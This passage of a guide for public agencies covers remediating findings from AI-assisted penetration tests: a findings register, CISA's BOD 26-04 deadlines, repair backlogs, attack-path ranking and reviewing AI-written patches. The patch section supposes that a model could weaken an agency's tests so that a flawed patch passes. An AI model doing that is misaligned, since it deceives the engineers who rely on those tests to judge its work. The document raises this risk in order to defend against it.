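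| Summary | Can come out quickly and show whether repairs are on schedule | Gives engineers little to act on, and totals are easy to misread |

Anonymity works for a water utility, because there are thousands of them, but not for a country's only tax office, where a delayed report would work better. A summary suits a programme that covers many departments, such as the UK hackathons.

Most agencies should combine three forms of reporting. They can warn similar bodies privately at once, publish a summary with the test conditions within a few months, and release an anonymised technical account after the repairs. They should set the summary's publication date before the test, when nobody yet knows whether the result will be embarrassing. If a critical weakness is still unrepaired on that date, the summary can give the number of overdue repairs without describing them.

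An agency may not have the final say over whether its report is released, because someone can request it under freedom of information law. In the UK, the agency can withhold details that would help someone commit a crime, but only if the public interest in withholding them outweighs the public interest in releasing them. Withholding is much easier to justify for an annex of unrepaired flaws than for the whole report, which is a practical reason to put those flaws in a separate annex from the start of drafting.

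## Fixing the weaknesses and testing again

Attackers can exploit the flaws listed in the restricted annex until someone repairs them. Repairs often take longer than the test did because they need money, a weekend when few people use the system, or a supplier's cooperation, and most of the people involved have other work.

### From confirmed finding to closure

Every confirmed finding should go into one register, where it stays until somebody proves that it is fixed. The licensing agency's critical finding, a maintenance account's password in a shared folder, would go through these steps:

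1. Owner: the head of case systems accepts the finding in writing. An owner who thinks it belongs to someone else keeps it until that person accepts it.
2. Deadline: the clock starts when a person confirms the finding, since the final report may come weeks later.
3. Temporary protection: within a day, staff change the password, remove it from the folder and stop the account from signing in from ordinary staff computers.
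4. Repair: within two weeks, staff restrict the account to the files it needs. They also find out why the password was in the folder, because a script that still reads it from there will lead someone to put it back.
5. Retest: a tester tries to reach the case files again.
6. Closure: someone other than the owner looks at the retest and closes the entry.

In the retest, the tester repeats the recorded steps, which should now fail. This takes about an hour but proves only that the old route is closed. The tester then gives the agent the same goal and starting access and lets it look for another route. Before the repair, the agent reached the files in four of six runs. If its chance of success were still two in three, the chance of six failures in a row would be about 1 in 700, so six failures are good evidence that the repair made a difference. But they are also consistent with a success rate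 of up to 39 per cent, so they don't show that the files are safe.

When a weakness has no affordable repair, the agency needs a signed acceptance of risk from someone who answers for the service. This is usually the director, since an IT manager can't accept a risk on behalf of licence holders. The document should state what could happen, why repair is impossible, which protections are in place and when the acceptance expires, because without an expiry date an exception meant for one year can easily last ten.

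### CISA's deadlines for federal agencies

The United States has set legal deadlines for part of this work. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to repair the most dangerous software flaws quickly and lets them defer others. CISA did this partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on the flaw.

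The directive binds federal civilian agencies. Its text, reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, excludes national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. The directive covers systems that others run on an agency's behalf, but contractors have to comply only if their contracts say so. State and local bodies do not have to follow it, though CISA encourages them to.

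Agencies had to update their procedures by 7 August 2026 and must meet the repair deadlines from 7 December. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, set the same December date for cloud providers. A late provider can keep its certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, but loses it after that.

#### Four factors and five deadlines

The deadline for each flaw depends on four yes-or-no questions:

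- Listed: is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which records flaws that attackers have already used?
- Exposed: can strangers reach the affected machine from the internet or another public network?
- Automatable: can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit the flaw?
- Total control: would the attacker gain full control of the software, and not just limited control?

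CISA publishes the answers to all but the question about exposure, which depends on the agency's own network. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the directive's deadlines for all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to this:

| Deadline in calendar days | Flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for earlier compromise | Listed, with total control, and also exposed or automatable or both |
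| 3 days | Exposed and automatable, and either listed or giving total control, but not both |
| 14 days | Listed, with no more than one other factor. Also unlisted flaws that are exposed and have one other factor |
| 60 days | Unlisted flaws that are only exposed, only automatable, or automatable with total control |
| Next major upgrade or rebuild | No factors, or total control alone |

The three-day deadline therefore applies whenever at least three of the four factors are present. Published summaries differ on this rule. In AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, correctly gives it as three or more. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* uses a flaw with all four factors as its example, so a hurried reader could conclude that all four are required. Tenable's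 *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) applies the three-day deadline and the compromise check too broadly, to every listed flaw that gives total control. The directive allows 14 days if such a flaw is neither exposed nor automatable.

The repair period starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency records in the federal reporting system that a machine has it, whichever happens first. Read literally, this means that if a penetration test finds a flaw CISA listed last year, the repair is already overdue. An agency may get more time by taking the machine off the internet, and it gets less if CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue.

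#### Two invented findings

Suppose the licensing agency is a US federal body and its test finds two software flaws:

| | Flaw in the public portal | Flaw in the old case-file server |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Yes | No |
| Exposed | Yes | No |
| Automatable | Yes | No |
| Control | Partial | Total |
| Deadline | 3 days | Next major upgrade or rebuild |

If the agency takes the portal off the internet, two factors remain and it has 14 days to fix the flaw. If the flaw gave an attacker total control, three factors would remain even after disconnection, so the agency would gain no time.

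The second result should worry the director because the server holds every licence holder's records and its next major upgrade may be a long way off. The directive's criteria include how much control an attacker would gain over the software, but not what data the machine holds. However, the directive's deadlines are maximums, so the agency can act sooner.

#### Checking for an earlier break-in

A repair keeps new attackers out but doesn't remove one who is already inside. For the most serious flaws, agencies must therefore examine the machine for signs of compromise within the same three days. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the recommended timetable, in hours after CISA lists the flaw:

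| Hours | Work |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Decide whether the check applies, call in the response team and set up communications that the attacker can't read |
| 2 to 24 | Save the evidence that disappears when a machine loses power, then install the fix |
| 6 to 24 | Contain the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the attacker |
| 24 to 48 | Look for unauthorised access, movement to other machines and stolen data |
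| 48 to 72 | Write up what happened and recommend the next steps |

Staff who install the fix before saving the evidence may never find out whether anyone got in. The hours also include nights and weekends. If CISA lists a flaw at six on a Friday evening, an agency with one analyst on call has until eight to decide whether the check applies, and a drill can test whether it can meet that deadline.

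Butera said CISA could help agencies with the analysis, but they shouldn't count on this help at short notice, because CISA is short of staff and has dropped several free services. Its priorities are also changing. In *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, Geller (2026) reports that the agency's acting chief used an internal memo to tell senior leaders to consider a new set of priorities in every decision. A public body that relies on a particular CISA service should ask whether the service will continue before including it in a response plan.

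#### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers only flaws with a CVE number, which means they are listed in a public catalogue of weaknesses in particular products. A password in a shared folder, a badly configured certificate service, an account with too many permissions and an alarm that nobody answers have no CVE number. These weaknesses let CISA's own red team take over Organisation A, so an agency could meet every deadline and still be vulnerable to the same attack.

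CISA took this into account. According to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*, the directive prioritises the edge of the network because intruders who are already inside mostly misuse legitimate tools. CISA expects agencies to counter these intruders with network segmentation, hardened systems and stronger sign-in checks. This is a sensible division of work, but managers tend to fund whatever has a deadline, and the three-day deadline does not cover these measures.

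*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, identifies two further gaps: flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, and flaws that have no patch. The first gap is only partial, because agencies must still fix an unlisted flaw within three days if it is exposed, can be exploited automatically and gives an attacker total control. When a patch is very hard to install, agencies have to ask CISA what to do.

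A public body can fill some of these gaps by asking the same questions about weaknesses that have no CVE number. Attackers often use stored passwords. At the licensing agency, an agent exploited one without help, and the account could read every case file. Exposure is the only condition not met, so by analogy the agency has three days to fix the weakness and should also check whether anyone has already misused the account.

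### How long repairs take in practice

Few organisations come close to these deadlines. According to figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which CISA cited and CyberScoop quoted, organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to a full repair rose to 43 days. That median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished repairing, so it understates how long flaws typically stayed open.

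CISA defends the three-day deadline by arguing that it will seldom apply. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1 per cent of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day deadline and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. An agency with more machines on the internet would have a larger share of urgent flaws, but AFCEA presents these figures as if they covered federal agencies in general.

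Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The directive's table partly supports his first point. If a flaw changes from "not automatable" to "automatable" and nothing else changes, the deadline shortens in six of the eight cases. AI agents are making more attacks automatable, so the 1 per cent will probably grow. FedRAMP already tells cloud providers to assume that a flaw is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't.

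Even three days may be too slow, because the deadline isn't counted from the day the software's maker releases the fix. In October 2026, CISA gave agencies until Thursday the 29th to deal with PHP flaws that attackers were exploiting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). If these were the two flaws fixed on 21 October, agencies could meet the deadline and still leave attackers eight days to study the fixes.

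Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow. A council with two engineers would do better to copy the order of priority and set deadlines it can meet.

### When findings arrive faster than repairs

If an agency confirms 40 findings a month and its staff can repair 25, the queue grows by 15 a month and reaches 180 after a year. A new finding then waits just over seven months if staff repair the oldest first.

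The agency now buys more tests, which add ten confirmed findings a month. The queue grows by 25 a month and reaches 300 after a year. By then, a new finding waits a year for repair. The agency knows about more of its weaknesses but has repaired no more of them, and staff must spend time checking the extra reports. More testing is still worthwhile if it finds a weakness serious enough to go to the front of the queue.

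Setting priorities means that the findings left waiting are the less dangerous ones, which is the purpose of CISA's "next upgrade" category, but it doesn't reduce how many are left. If three of the 40 findings are urgent and staff repair those immediately, they have time for 22 of the other 37, and the remaining 15 still join the backlog.

The agency can slow the queue's growth by hiring people or by removing a common cause of findings. If 12 of each month's findings are passwords stored in files, a proper password store could cut new findings to 28 a month, and the queue would grow by only three. Managers should track the number of open findings, the age of the oldest critical one and the number that come back after repair, because the number of tests completed can rise every year while security gets worse.

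### Ranking by attack path

Severity ratings and CISA's table both treat flaws one at a time, but attackers combine them. *SSVC Just Got Teeth*, by the security company Securin, gives the example of a flaw in an exposed web server and another in the Windows sign-in system. Considered separately, each can be deferred, but together they let an intruder go from the internet to control of the whole Windows network. Securin has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a ranking product, but AISI's test of its cloud platform supports it.

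To rank by path, staff write out each route that the test found to an important system and look for steps that the routes share. The licensing agency might have these:

- Staff account, then the shared folder, then the maintenance account, then the case files.
- Supplier's credentials, then administrator's rights in the cloud, then the shared folder, then the maintenance account, then the case files.
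- Flaw in the portal, then the portal's server, then the maintenance account, then the case files.

Removing the password from the shared folder blocks two of the three attack routes. Restricting the maintenance account blocks all three, so it should come first even if the portal flaw has a higher severity rating. A federal agency would still have to repair the portal within three days, and would use the routes to rank the remaining fixes.

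The list contains only the routes a tester found, and an agent that favours one approach may miss others. After repairing a step that several routes share, the agency should ask the tester to look for a way round it and keep the other findings on the register until that test is done.

### Patches written by AI

An AI model that finds a flaw in source code can usually propose a repair as well. This is most useful for code that the public body owns, such as a department's web services. For commercial products, the public body generally has to wait for the maker's fix.

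A proposed patch can stop the demonstrated attack and leave the underlying flaw in place, for instance by blocking one form of harmful input and letting a slightly different one through. It can also break something the public uses, or introduce a new flaw. Before accepting one, the body should check that:

- the recorded attack works on the old code and fails on the new code
- variations of the attack fail too, preferably ones that a different model or a person devised
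- the service's existing tests still pass
- an engineer who knows the service has read every changed line and can explain why the change works
- staff can quickly return to the old version if something goes wrong.

The model should not be able to edit the tests, because it could weaken them to make a bad patch pass. It also should not be able to install its own patch on the live service. For an urgent flaw, the engineer can shorten the review by choosing a smaller change, such as switching off the affected feature until a full repair is ready.

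Using a model to write patches saves only part of the repair time, because staff must still review, test and install each patch. Suppose the agency's staff spend 200 hours a month on 25 repairs, each taking three hours to write and five to review, test and install. If a model does all the writing but its patches need an extra hour of review, each repair takes six hours and staff can complete 33 a month. With 40 new findings a month, the queue still grows by seven. Better automatic tests might save more time than a better model.

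### Replacing old systems

Some systems have no patch available because their makers no longer support them. In February 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices from their networks, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. Edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, connect an organisation's network to the outside world. The order, Directive 26-02, sets deadlines over 24 months for listing, reporting and removing the unsupported devices.

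Edge devices are a good place to start because attackers can reach them directly and replacing a firewall is much easier than replacing a case-management system. The licensing agency's old server is inside the network, so a similar order wouldn't cover it. Like many other government bodies with legacy systems, the agency has to protect the server until it has the money to replace it.

Staff can put the server behind a gateway that admits only the case-handling software and a few named accounts, and block its connections to the internet. They can also move closed cases to offline storage, so that an intruder who gets in finds fewer records. The director signs the acceptance of risk for one year, and the document should include the cost of these protections so that the agency can compare the price of a replacement with what it spends on keeping the old server at the next budget round.

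### Keeping the lessons of exercises

Lessons from exercises are easier to lose than technical findings, because no scanner will report them again. The people who ran the exercise return to their normal jobs, and the lessons stay in a document that nobody has to act on. Many lessons are also too vague to complete. An agency can't tell when it has finished "improving communication", so someone eventually marks the lesson as done after a meeting.

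The remedy is to enter each lesson in the same register as the technical findings, with an owner and a deadline, and to word it so that someone can test it:

| Lesson as people tend to write it | Wording for the register | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify who can disconnect suppliers | The on-call analyst may disconnect the backup supplier for four hours without asking | A signed approval, and an analyst on night duty who can explain it without prompting |
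| Improve out-of-hours contact | A director or deputy answers within ten minutes at any hour | Three unannounced calls, at least one of them at a weekend |
| Raise awareness of the backup channel | Everyone in the response team can join it without the agency's e-mail | A timed switch during the next drill |
| Review recovery plans | Staff can rebuild the case-file system within two days | A timed rebuild in a separate environment |

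A new policy document alone will not close any of these weaknesses. The register should also record who held each role at the time, because a lesson can be lost when that person leaves. For example, a new deputy director may not know that the night analyst will ring them. The agency can therefore reopen the entry whenever someone new takes over the role.

The planner of the next exercise should start from the register. Testing an old lesson with an unannounced inject shows whether the agency has changed or has only updated its plan. If the same lesson comes up again, it should go to the agency head with an explanation of why the earlier fix failed, which may be that its owner lacked the authority or money to carry it out.

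### When to test again

An annual test is a reasonable minimum, but an agency should also test again when something has made the last result unreliable:

| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| Staff repair a critical weakness | The recorded attack, then several runs towards the same goal |
| A major system change, such as a new supplier, a move to the cloud or a new sign-in system | Routes that pass through the changed part, after updating the staging copy |
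| A markedly stronger model appears | The saved staging environment, with the same instructions, starting access and time limit |
| CISA lists a flaw that the agency had deferred | Whether the flaw is still present, and whether anyone has used it |
| An acceptance of risk expires | Whether the temporary protections still work |
| The on-call team or the monitoring company changes | A short drill outside office hours |

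Developers release new models too often for an agency to retest after each one, so it should decide in advance what counts as "markedly stronger". A simple rule is to count a model as markedly stronger if it completes a public test that the previously used model failed. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. If models keep improving at their recent pace, an agency following this rule might retest about twice a year.

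An agency with 180 open findings doesn't need a full test every time a new model comes out. It can use the model to test the repaired critical weaknesses and the routes to its most important system, and spend the rest of the money on repairs. A stronger model is also a good reason to reread the signed risk acceptances. If the director accepted a weakness because exploiting it would take a skilled person several weeks, and an agent can now do it overnight, the agency should withdraw the acceptance without waiting for it to expire.
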